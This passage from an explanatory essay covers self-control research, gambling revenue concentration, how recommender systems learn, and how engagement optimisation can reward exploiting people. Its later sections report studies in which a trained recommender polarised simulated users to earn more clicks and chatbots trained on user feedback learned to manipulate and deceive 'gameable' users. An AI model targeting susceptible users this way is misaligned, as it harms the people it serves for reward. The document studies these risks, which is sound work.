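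Even the conflict is hard to prove, because people who change their minds may simply have learned something new. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) shows that very few patterns of changed choices rule this out. Researchers can find stronger evidence when people put a price on their options, roughly as they did when asked about giving up the limit tool.

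People also sign up for commitments that make little sense. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered people some contracts that rewarded them for going to the gym more and others that rewarded them for going less. About half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer. Taking a contract was only weakly related to how inconsistent people's choices were over time, and demand for the contracts fell when the researchers made people more aware of this inconsistency. Confusion or a wish to please the researchers could explain these results.

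Allcott and colleagues answer that their participants kept their limits for weeks, whereas the gym study recorded a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. Participants who set tighter limits also reported more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. These points are a good reply to doubts about whether the conflict was real, but they don't show whether the limits were wise. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that people who only partly understand their own bias often choose the wrong commitment and end up worse off.

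How people feel afterwards is better evidence on that question. Both the paid group and the limit group reported losing less sleep and less often using their phones longer than intended, and the limit group became more positive about their phones' effect on their lives. Overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the paid group, mostly through better concentration, and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 in the limit group. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. People seem to have been somewhat better off following their plans than their impulses, at least over a few weeks.

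People with a problem may also never ask for a limit, because weak self-control is only one reason people overuse things. In *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) linked surveys of 444 frequent American sports bettors to their betting accounts. They offered participants a bonus for betting less and asked what it was worth to them. Participants valued it at $17.58 on average, compared with $15.72 for people with no self-control problem. The extra $1.86 is what participants would pay to restrain themselves. They expected the bonus to cut their betting by $274, so they would pay 0.7 cents per dollar of betting avoided.

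Their mistaken beliefs cost them far more. The average bettor expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar. Someone who expects to win has no reason to ask for a limit. Even bettors who saw that they had a self-control problem often declined a limit, apparently to keep their options open. These bettors were unusually well educated and had fewer gambling problems than typical weekly bettors, so both figures may be too low for bettors in general.

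### Demand curves and delay discounting

Psychologists have two quicker ways to compare individuals. One is the demand curve, which shows how much a person would consume at each price. Researchers usually get it from a questionnaire that asks, for example, how many drinks someone would buy in an evening if each cost nothing, $1, $5 and so on. The curve gives several measures, including how much the person would consume for free, the most they would spend at any price and the price at which they would stop buying.

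Suppose two people would each have six drinks if drinks were free. At $5 a drink, one would buy five and the other none. Their free consumption would show no difference between them, much as total cocaine intake failed to separate the compulsive rats from the others. The work an animal will do for a dose is comparable to the money a person will spend on a drink.

Delay discounting measures how quickly a reward loses value as it moves into the future. A common formula is

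value now = A / (1 + kD)

where $A$ is the amount, $D$ the delay and $k$ the person's discount rate. With $D$ in days and a $k$ of 0.01, $100 in 30 days is worth about $77 now. With a $k$ of 0.1 it is worth $25. Researchers estimate $k$ by asking people to choose between smaller amounts now and larger amounts later.

These measures predict later problems, but not strongly. In 2007, James MacKillop and James Murphy gave a questionnaire about buying drinks to 51 heavy-drinking students, who then received brief counselling. Those who had been willing to spend more, or to keep buying at higher prices, were drinking more six months later, even after accounting for how much they drank at the start. Janet Audrain-McGovern and colleagues (2009) followed 947 American adolescents from about age 15 to 21 and found that a discount rate one standard deviation higher went with 11 percent higher odds of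 taking up smoking. If 20 percent of teenagers with an average discount rate took up smoking, about 22 percent of those with the higher rate would. Michael Amlung and colleagues (2017) pooled studies of some 56,000 people and found a correlation of 0.14 between discounting and addictive behaviour, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in addictive behaviour between people.

Neither measure shows whether people want to change. A steep discounter may be content with favouring the present, and a diabetic will buy insulin at almost any price without wanting to stop using it. A discount rate is also a general trait, so it can't show which videos someone will struggle to stop watching. Demand curves are more promising because researchers could in principle draw a separate one for each person and each kind of content.

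### Why sellers look for the heaviest users

A small share of gambling customers provides most of the money. In *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, Forrest and McHale (2024) analysed a year of transactions from about 140,000 British accounts. Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers* reports that the top 10 percent of these customers supplied 79 percent of revenue and the top 1 percent about 37 percent. In *Differences in online gambling expenditure*, Auer and Griffiths studied 926,086 online gamblers in six countries. The share of money bet by the top 20 percent ranged from 79 percent in the Netherlands to 95 percent in the United States.

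Account records do not show who has a gambling problem, so researchers need surveys, but people remember their gambling badly. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 514 Australian bettors in which only 4.1 percent could state their last month's result to within 10 percent. CT Mirror (2024) reports survey estimates from a study for the state of Connecticut, in which problem gamblers made up 1.8 percent of residents and provided 21.5 percent of legal gambling revenue. Their share of revenue ranged from 12.4 percent for lotteries to 51 percent for sports betting. At-risk gamblers made up another 4.9 percent of residents, and the two groups together provided nearly 71 percent of the total revenue.

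Big spenders and problem gamblers overlap only partly. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, describes a Finnish survey in which the top 4.2 percent of gamblers accounted for half of all spending. Only 29 percent of these top spenders were problem gamblers, though that was about ten times the rate in the whole sample. Christine Clark of UC San Diego quotes a researcher who found that much American online gambling revenue comes from wealthy people, while the people with the most problems are more likely to be poorer and to gamble smaller amounts.

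Spending in video games is similarly concentrated. Meschik, Hammer and colleagues surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils for *Heavy spenders in digital games* (2026) and found that 10 percent of players accounted for 61.4 percent of in-game spending. These heavy spenders had higher rates of gaming disorder and gambling disorder, and did not come from richer families.

Loot boxes, in-game purchases with random contents, attract problem gamblers in particular. In *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, a 2019 survey of 1,172 players, problem gamblers spent an average of $38.24 a month on them, compared with $11.14 for people without gambling problems. Problem gamblers were 18 percent of the sample and, by these averages, accounted for about 34 percent of the spending.

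*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* found that problem gamblers spent less in the game *Heroes of the Storm* after it removed loot boxes, and that spending fell more among those with more severe gambling problems. The result was not statistically significant under one stricter test. If the result holds, it is evidence that problem gamblers are susceptible to loot boxes in particular, rather than inclined to spend more on everything, because they could still have spent their money on the rest of the game.

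If 1 percent of customers bring in 37 percent of revenue, as in the British figures, each of them brings in as much on average as about 58 other customers. A company therefore has a strong incentive to find more of them, whether they are rich people happy with their spending or people who can't stop. It can't tell the two apart from its sales records. Economists have modelled how firms profit when customers misjudge themselves. The incentive to find such heavy users is probably weaker for a service that earns money from viewing time, because nobody can watch for more than 24 hours a day.

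Some game companies have at least considered tailoring their offers to individual players. Meschik and colleagues cite industry patents for adjusting prices to a player's past spending and for altering the odds in loot boxes, though outsiders can rarely check whether a game uses these methods.

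## How recommender systems learn what holds one person's attention

To tailor a feed, a company has to predict how a person will respond to videos they have not seen. Recommender systems make these predictions from records of what that person and millions of others have done.

### From a skipped video to a new ranking

Recommender systems learn what holds a person's attention from behaviour. *Control your scroll on TikTok*, a one-page guide from the New Zealand online safety organisation Netsafe, lists what TikTok learns from, including likes, comments, shares, searches, the accounts a person follows, how long they watch each video and whether they finish it. The guide also lists what people with similar interests have enjoyed. An app can record replays and the time of day too, though the guide doesn't mention them.

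Recommender systems can learn from deliberate signals, such as likes, and from implicit ones, such as watch time, which people produce whether or not they mean anything by it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues explain in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (2026) that TikTok's feed relies on these implicit signals from the start, while other social networks first ask new users whom they want to follow. TikTok users therefore have less explicit control over what they see. TikTok (2023) describes the process slightly differently, saying that the feed begins with interests a new user states and then adjusts.

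The system represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, or vector. It finds the values that best predict users' recorded responses, so items that appeal to the same people end up with similar vectors. Designers usually don't decide what the numbers stand for. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted such a model to viewing on Netflix. Without any information about genre, it placed the dating show *Love Is Blind* close to *Married at First Sight* and far from the action film *Faster*.

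Two numbers are enough to show how the learning works. Suppose that in an invented system the first number happens to track cooking and the second true crime. A new user starts at (0.5, 0.5). To predict the response to a clip, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. It counts a skip as 0, one full viewing as 1 and a replay as 2. After each clip it corrects the user's vector:

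new user vector = old user vector + 0.5 × (actual response − predicted response) × clip vector

The user skips a cooking lesson whose vector is (1, 0). The prediction was 0.5 and the response was 0, so the correction is 0.5 × (−0.5) × (1, 0) = (−0.25, 0). Then the user replays a true-crime clip whose vector is (0.2, 1). The prediction was 0.55 and the response was 2, so the correction is 0.5 × 1.45 × (0.2, 1) = (0.145, 0.725).

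| | User vector | Prediction for cooking lesson (1, 0) | Prediction for true-crime clip (0.2, 1) | Prediction for restaurant poisoning clip (0.5, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| After the skip | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| After the replay | (0.395, 1.225) | 0.40 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

The user has never seen the clip about the restaurant poisoning, but the system's prediction of how they will respond to it has nearly doubled. The rule has the same form as the earlier equation for dopamine and reward, in which the size of the surprise determines how much an animal learns. Real systems take smaller steps, use longer vectors and also correct the clips' vectors.

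Newer systems often recompute the user's vector each time. Zielnicki and colleagues' model computes it from the titles a person has watched, weighting some more heavily than others. According to Social Media Today, X's model uses the last 128 posts a person engaged with.

A feed usually predicts several responses to each item and combines them. X describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the version released in January 2026 relies on these predictions instead of features that engineers designed by hand. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reports that in the code Twitter published in 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply 27 times as much. If a user has a 20 percent chance of liking a post and a 1 percent chance of replying to it, those two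 responses add 0.5 × 0.20 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37 to its score. A post with a 40 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a reply gets only about 0.25. With such weights, a user who finds it hard to resist arguing with strangers would see more posts that are likely to draw them into an argument.

A system that always showed the items with the highest predictions would get no feedback on its predictions for the rest. Many systems therefore explore, which means they sometimes show items with lower predictions. One method is to add a bonus for uncertainty. If one clip has a predicted response of 1.30, give or take 0.05, and another has 1.10, give or take 0.40, adding the margins gives scores of 1.35 and 1.50, so the second clip ranks higher. Netflix's system includes some random exploration, and TikTok lists new content exploration among the aims of its feed. Exploration can introduce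 people to things they love, but it could also reveal a susceptibility that they had never shown before.

### Why a preference and a susceptibility look alike

The system makes the same correction to the vector whether the user replayed the true-crime clip out of fascination with the case or despite meaning to go to bed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to that of a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. They assume that the platform, like the host, wants to make users happy but can observe only their behaviour.

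In their model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side gets an average value v̄ from each item it wants, and every item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, and then the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". On average:

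items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the items the user wanted and the part with p covers the items watched after that. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose v̄ is 2 and W is 1, so each wanted item adds 1 to the net benefit and each unwanted item subtracts 1.

| Feed | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
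|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.83 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| As hard to stop as the user will accept | 0.83 | 0.86 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

Making the user's interest last longer and making the feed more moreish, or harder to stop, both lengthen the session from 6 items to 10. The first change raises the user's benefit to 10 and the second cuts it to 2, but a platform that records only session lengths can't tell which change it has made. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions reach 12 items, and after that the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

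Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, because the things that are hardest to put down may also be the most valuable. If value rises steeply enough with moreishness, users benefit from increases in moreishness up to a point, then start to lose. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the inner conflict differs between people. Some people struggle to stop eating nuts and others don't, which is a difference in specific susceptibility. A recommender makes the same predictions for two people with identical viewing records, even if one would endorse every minute and the other almost none.

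The model shows that this confusion can happen, but not how often it does. It treats the reflective side's wishes as the person's true preferences, as Allcott and colleagues treated limits that people set in advance, and it leaves out habit. It also assumes that users know how much they gain from visiting overall, so they quit before visiting makes them worse off. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep coming back even when it does. Real platforms have more data than session length, though, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a little extra data could help to separate the two cases.

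### How much personalisation adds

The best public estimates come from Netflix, mostly in papers by its employees. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted their model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million American users, who could choose from some 7,000 titles. They then simulated other ways of choosing recommendations. They defined engagement as the chance that a person watches anything on a given day.

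| Recommendations | Engagement compared with the current system |
|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% |

Matrix factorisation, the basic form of the user and item vector method, was the state of the art around 2015. If current engagement is 100, popularity ranking gives 88 and matrix factorisation gives 96. Matrix factorisation therefore provides two-thirds of the gain from personalisation, and later methods provide the rest. In terms of the earlier formula, popularity ranking uses only each title's average pull. Also accounting for the match between person and title raises engagement from 88 to 100, or by about 14 percent.

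These figures come from simulations, but the researchers checked the model against a real experiment. In each of eight groups of about a million users, Netflix showed some categories more often and others less. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift correlated at 0.86 with the actual shifts. Worse recommendations would probably cause larger losses than those simulated, because users would learn to trust them less.

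Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people who get a recommendation for a title are so much more likely to watch it than an average person who doesn't. About 51 percent of the difference is because the system picks people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 7 percent is the effect the recommendation would have on anyone, and 42 percent is because it has a larger effect on the people the system picks. In the model, a recommendation gives every user the same boost, and its effect varies only with their tastes and the other titles on offer, so the 42 percent can't show that the system finds people who are easily led.

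In a second Netflix paper, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that followed about 8.6 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix released. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 percent and the number of days people watched by 0.21 percent. These gains came from two months of fine-tuning a system that already personalised heavily, and the increase in viewing days is about a twentieth of the 4 percent that Zielnicki and colleagues attribute to a decade of progress.

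People in the improved group also watched 1.3 percent more titles for at least half an hour or to the end, so they weren't just starting more titles and giving up. They gave a thumbs-up to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played, perhaps because they liked the additional titles less, but the ratio of positive to negative ratings did not measurably change. Neither paper examined whether people regretted the additional viewing, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about users' welfare.

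Trials that removed personalisation have found effects of very different sizes. David Holtz and colleagues (2020) recommended podcasts to about 900,000 Spotify users, basing the choice for some on the music they had played and for the others on what was popular with people of similar age and background. The personalised group streamed 29 percent more podcasts. When Tianshu Sun and colleagues stopped using personal data to choose homepage recommendations for some Alibaba shoppers, clicks on those recommendations fell by more than half. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram than people who kept the usual feed.

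Part of the reason is that the trials measured different things. The Alibaba figure covers clicks on one block of a page, and a shopper who finds nothing there can still use the search box. Netflix's 12 percent covers viewing on the whole service, including titles people search for and series they are partway through. The effect also depends on what replaces the personalised ranking. A chronological Facebook feed still consists largely of posts from friends and pages the user chose, so it is still personal, unlike a list of bestsellers. Personalisation also needs data. On a German news site, Christian Peukert and colleagues (2024) found that the algorithm got more clicks than a human editor on average, but that the editor did relatively better with readers the site had little data on.

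All these trials measured how much people used a service. People who spent a fifth less time on Facebook may have been glad to have that time back, or they may have missed their friends' posts.

### Personalised clips in the brain scanner

Wadsley and Ihssen (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies*, describe a 2021 brain-imaging experiment in which Conghui Su and colleagues showed 30 TikTok users unfamiliar clips, some from their own feeds and some that the app recommends to new users. The personalised clips produced more activity in the default mode network, which helps to process information about oneself, and in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. The nucleus accumbens, which responds when people get likes on their own photos, did not become more active during either kind of clip. Wadsley and Ihssen report no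 correlation between brain activity and the participants' scores on a questionnaire about TikTok addiction.

A later study by an overlapping team did not find the same response in the dopamine region. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior*, scanned 25 students and analysed data from 23. The control clips, described as randomly assembled, came from a newly registered account and were the same for everyone. Ninety-one percent of participants preferred their own clips, which produced more activity than the control clips in the medial prefrontal cortex and part of the thalamus. Watching the videos did not activate the ventral tegmental area or the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. The results may differ because Su's team examined the small dopamine regions separately, while Yang's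 searched the whole brain.

In the same paper, mice repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate the corresponding prefrontal and thalamic regions, so Yang and colleagues link these regions to motivation. But activity in a region involved in motivation doesn't show that someone is unable to stop watching. The students also had no option to stop, because they were watching a fixed sequence in a scanner.

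Studies of this size can show that people's brains respond differently, on average, to clips from their own feeds. They can't establish whether the cause is liking, wanting or familiarity with the subject, and they provide little evidence about any one viewer. A better control would be to show each participant clips from another participant's feed. Every clip would then be personalised for somebody, so a difference in response would more clearly reflect the match between the clip and the viewer.

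In a newer experiment by Tiantian Hong and colleagues, the final sample of 56 young adults could skip videos (Setionago, 2026, *Short-video viewing temporarily shuts down cognitive control networks, study finds*). Activity fell below baseline in two brain regions involved in self-control while they watched videos to the end, and in one of those regions during videos they skipped. The drop was smaller in people with more of the brain chemical glutamate in one of these regions, but the researchers did not assess compulsive use in detail. They also counted a video as "liked" if the person watched all of it, as recommender systems do, so the experiment can't separate enjoyment from difficulty stopping either.

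### Where the process breaks down

Predictions are least reliable for unusual items, because few people have watched them. Aridor and colleagues found that Netflix's improvements moved viewing away from the biggest hits and towards moderately popular titles, while the least popular half of the catalogue barely gained. When the system has little information about a title, it tends to recommend something popular instead. Its predictions depend heavily on other people's data. When Zielnicki and colleagues refitted their model with only 1 percent of their users, its fit to the experiment's results was nearly 60 percent worse.

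A recommender should therefore find a susceptibility more easily if a sizeable minority shares it than if almost nobody else has it. But rarity gives only limited protection, because someone who replays the same odd kind of clip every night leaves plenty of evidence in their own history.

Shared accounts also make each person's preferences harder to learn. Suppose a parent with the vector (1, 0) and a child with the vector (0, 1) use one login, and the system learns the average, (0.5, 0.5). It predicts a response of 0.5 to a clip at (1, 0) and 0.8 to a clip at (0.8, 0.8), so it shows the mixed clip. But either viewer would respond to the mixed clip with 0.8 and to a clip that matches their own vector with 1. A system can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the last few minutes of viewing, since recent viewing is evidence of who is watching.

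Giving more weight to recent behaviour also helps when a person's mood changes. If X's model uses the last 128 posts, its predictions may draw on a single evening for a heavy user and on several weeks for an occasional one. But a feed that adapts quickly to a sleepless night will suit the person when they may be least able to stop, and may suit them badly the next morning. Real behaviour is also less consistent than that of the automated accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, which watched, skipped or marked videos "Not Interested" according to fixed rules. The researchers warn that people are less persistent and rarely stick to one topic.

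A recommender can only pick the closest match in its catalogue, so even a perfect estimate of what would hold someone's attention is of limited use if no such item exists. For the user at (0.395, 1.225), the closest match might be a mediocre clip about a crime in a kitchen, and a person with rarer tastes might get nothing close. This restricts a service with 7,000 titles more than one to which people upload new videos every minute. A system that could generate the missing item would largely avoid the problem.

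## When maximising engagement rewards exploiting a person

Any harm from predicting what will hold someone's attention comes from what the system's objective rewards. If an exploit keeps someone watching longer than the best honest alternative would, training for watch time favours the exploit, even if nobody at the company has thought of it or would approve of it.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a mild case of unplanned engagement. A platform ran a content moderation campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign, and engagement stayed higher after it ended. The extra engagement may have suited those users, since a recommender can also discover real interests this way. The experiment shows that good intentions don't determine what a system learns, but it doesn't show that this system exploited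 anyone.

Maximising engagement rewards exploiting a person only if the exploit scores higher than anything honest the system could offer them and the score omits most of the harm to them. How much harm it omits depends partly on how far into the future the score extends.

### Short and long planning horizons

A system's planning horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its reward. With a horizon of one step, a feed picks whatever gets the best response now. It can still exploit an existing susceptibility, for example by showing arguments to a person who can't resist them. But it gains nothing from making that person more argumentative next week, because next week's response doesn't count. Changing people so that they become easier to satisfy usually lowers the reward at first, so it increases the total only over many steps.

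*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time the system shows him one, it receives a reward of −100. But this turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one yields +100. If leaving Bob alone yields nothing, showing him conspiracy theories yields a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. It therefore yields more reward than leaving him alone only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. The paper also proves, for a simple class of models, that if a one-way change in the person raises the long-run average reward, a system with a long enough planning horizon always gets more total reward by causing that change.

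Bob is also a problem for the idea that a susceptibility is a pull the person would not endorse on reflection, because he starts out wanting never to see such content and ends up always wanting to see it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that every rule either risks rewarding undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing.

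Companies already optimise recommendations over long horizons. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, tested reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that makes actions more likely when they earn more reward. The goal was to raise the long-term value of the ties between viewers and video creators. Among the 20 percent of users who got the system in late 2024, watch time rose by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. These figures don't show whether the system changed viewers or just served them better.

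A short horizon isn't a reliable safeguard either, because selection between systems can lengthen it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a learner predict two random numbers, both zero on average. Guessing above 0.5 for the second number made that guess worse but made the first number easier to predict next time. Ordinary training counted only the immediate error, so the learner kept guessing zero. They then trained several copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners now often came to guess above 0.5, because the copies that did so performed better later. In a simulated news feed, the same kind of selection made users' interests shift earlier, faster and further.

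A company does something similar when it compares versions of its feed over months and keeps the one that brings more people back. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest of a ranking method designed to bring people back to images they had saved. Each group had about 12 million users, and clicks on such return visits rose by about 1 percent. A comparison like this rewards any lasting effect on users, whether or not the engineers know what caused it.

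### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse the incentive to change people with a causal influence diagram. This is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects, with separate symbols for the system's decisions, the things they affect and the reward. For a feed, two kinds of path lead from a decision to the reward:

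recommendation → clicks → reward

recommendation → the user's interests → later clicks → reward

Designers want the system to earn its reward along the first path. The second path creates a possible incentive to change the user's interests, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering. The diagram can't show that a system will tamper, because that also requires a change in interests that would raise the reward and training that finds it. Their test for tampering compares the system's recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect people's interests.

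Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a simulation in which the incentive existed. Each simulated user received 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the system earned one point per click. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Each right-wing post a left-wing user saw raised their chance of clicking on left-wing posts, up to a maximum of 75 percent, and the reverse was true for right-wing users. They based this effect on research in which exposure to opposing views sometimes hardened people's own.

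The trained system worked in three stages. It used roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, which the user seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed posts from the user's own side. The centrist user, whom no post could polarise, was shown posts that centrists like. The system followed the same three stages with users who were not in its training.

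A rough calculation shows how the detour can bring more clicks overall. Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to raise the left-wing user's chance of clicking a left-wing post from 40 to 75 percent. Showing 30 left-wing posts would bring an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks, while showing eight right-wing posts and then 22 left-wing ones would bring 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3. After 14 posts, the detour would have brought only 5.3 expected clicks, compared with 5.6 for left-wing posts alone, so a system that planned only that far ahead would not choose it.

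Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple rule that showed random posts for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It scored about as high as the trained system. They find this worrying because training produced a policy that tampered with users even though other policies did nearly as well. But the rule's ten random posts included about three from the opposing side, which polarised users a little too, so its score doesn't show how well a feed would do if it never polarised anybody.

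The simulation has only three sources and five kinds of user, and the researchers built the polarising effect into it. It establishes that a standard learning method will find and use such an effect where one exists, but it can't show that real feeds have an effect of this size.

### Why exploiting a few people can be the best policy

The simulated recommender first identified the user, then chose its action. The same approach is also rewarded when the weakness already exists and only a few people have it. Suppose a chatbot receives a reward of +1 for manipulating one of the 2 percent of users who respond well to manipulation, −1 for manipulating anyone else, and 0 for an honest answer.

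| Policy | From the 2 percent | From the 98 percent | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate everyone | +1 | −1 | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Be honest with everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manipulate only the 2 percent | +1 | 0 | +0.02 |

The targeted policy is the best of the three. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "gameable user" for a person who can be led to give positive feedback by harmful means. The researchers trained chatbots on simulated users, and the chatbots learned to target the gameable ones.

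The table assumes that the system can tell the two groups apart. If it correctly identifies 90 percent of gameable users and misclassifies 1 percent of the others, targeting still averages 0.02 × 0.9 − 0.98 × 0.01, or about +0.008 per user. If it misclassifies 5 percent of the others, the average falls to −0.031 and honesty is better. The rarer gameable users are, the lower the false-alarm rate must be. For any one user, manipulation has the higher expected reward when the user is more than 50 percent likely to be gameable. Targeting also gains nothing unless gameable users reward manipulation more than they reward a good honest answer.

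Ordinary product testing would not reliably catch the targeted policy. A company would drop a chatbot that lost nearly a point per user, but the targeted version beats the honest one on average, so the company would keep it. It also matters whether the feedback comes from paid raters or from users. Williams and colleagues point out that when paid raters judge a model's answers, the model usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, and their ratings then reward answers that suit their individual weaknesses.

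### When a firm knows who misjudges themselves

Economists have studied a similar incentive in banking and credit. In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) ask what happens when a firm learns which customers are naive, meaning that they misjudge their own future behaviour. Their first example is a bank with no competitors that charges for keeping an account and for each dollar a customer overdraws. Naive customers mistakenly overdraw $2 more than they expect to and gain nothing from the extra $2.

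Naive customers overdraw heavily but expect to overdraw no more than anyone else, so they won't pay extra for an account in advance. A bank can profit from their mistake only through the overdraft fee. If heavy overdrawers instead valued the service and knew they would use it, a bank that recognised them would drop the fee and charge them more for the account.

| | Fee per dollar overdrawn, naive customers | Fee per dollar overdrawn, others | Loss to each naive customer | Bank's profit per customer | Total benefit per customer |
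|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank can't tell who is naive | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $5.13 | $4.88 |
| Bank can tell | $2.00 | $0 | $4.00 | $5.50 | $4.50 |

The last column adds the bank's profit to what customers gain or lose. When the bank knows who is naive, its profit rises but the total falls, because the high fee also deters naive customers from overdrafts that would have been useful to them.

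Their main application is credit, where borrowers underestimate their own present bias. The person in the earlier example has a β of 0.7 but believes it is 0.9. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, a lender charges this person about 43 percent for repaying late. In advance, the borrower expects a late payment of $1.43 to feel like 0.9 × $1.43, or $1.29, and so plans to pay $1 on time. When the $1 is due, the late payment feels like 0.7 × $1.43, or $1, and the borrower puts off paying. Lenders also lend more than is good for the borrower so that they can collect more of this interest, and they lend more to customers who are more likely to be naive.

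The total benefit doesn't always fall when firms know more about which customers are naive. With some mobile phone plans, careful customers give up useful calls to avoid charges, and a firm that recognised these customers could drop the charges for them. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that the total benefit can then rise, but in their model the information always either makes somebody worse off or changes nothing.

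Direct evidence that firms do this is limited. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite one study in which lenders aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated people, and another in which card companies offered less educated borrowers low introductory rates combined with high late fees. Users of a free video feed can lose time they didn't expect to, much as borrowers lose money to unexpected fees. For example, someone might open the app for ten minutes and stay for an hour.

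### Products that look better than they are

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that learns about the products instead. Some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning that for a while they seem better than they are, like a film with a gripping first hour or a credit card whose costs appear only later.

The 2023 working paper *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* describes a platform that offers a user one product at a time, at a price equal to the user's estimate of the chance that the product is good. Only bad products produce bad news, which eventually arrives, but not while the product is glossy. As long as no bad news arrives, the user's opinion of the product improves and the platform can charge more. Neither side knows which products are glossy before AI is introduced, but AI lets the platform tell from the behaviour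 of similar users, and the user doesn't realise that it can.

The result depends on how long the gloss lasts. Suppose that once the gloss has gone, a user takes an average of one week to discover that the product is bad. The model's formula then gives a 2 percent chance that the user still hasn't found out after four weeks if the gloss lasts a day on average, and a 94 percent chance if it lasts a year on average. When the gloss is brief, the platform earns little from a glossy product, so it uses its knowledge to steer the user towards better ones, and both gain. When the gloss lasts, the platform promotes glossy products, its profit rises and the user ends up worse off than before AI. Under some further assumptions, a larger range of products then harms the user more, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

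A clickbait headline loses its appeal within a minute. The harm from habitual late-night viewing, such as lost sleep or neglected friends, may take months to appear, and by then the viewer may not connect it to the habit. By this reasoning, better data should protect people from clickbait but expose them to habits like late-night viewing. The model is theoretical, though, and Acemoglu and colleagues say researchers still need to measure how common this kind of manipulation is.

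### What might hold a company back

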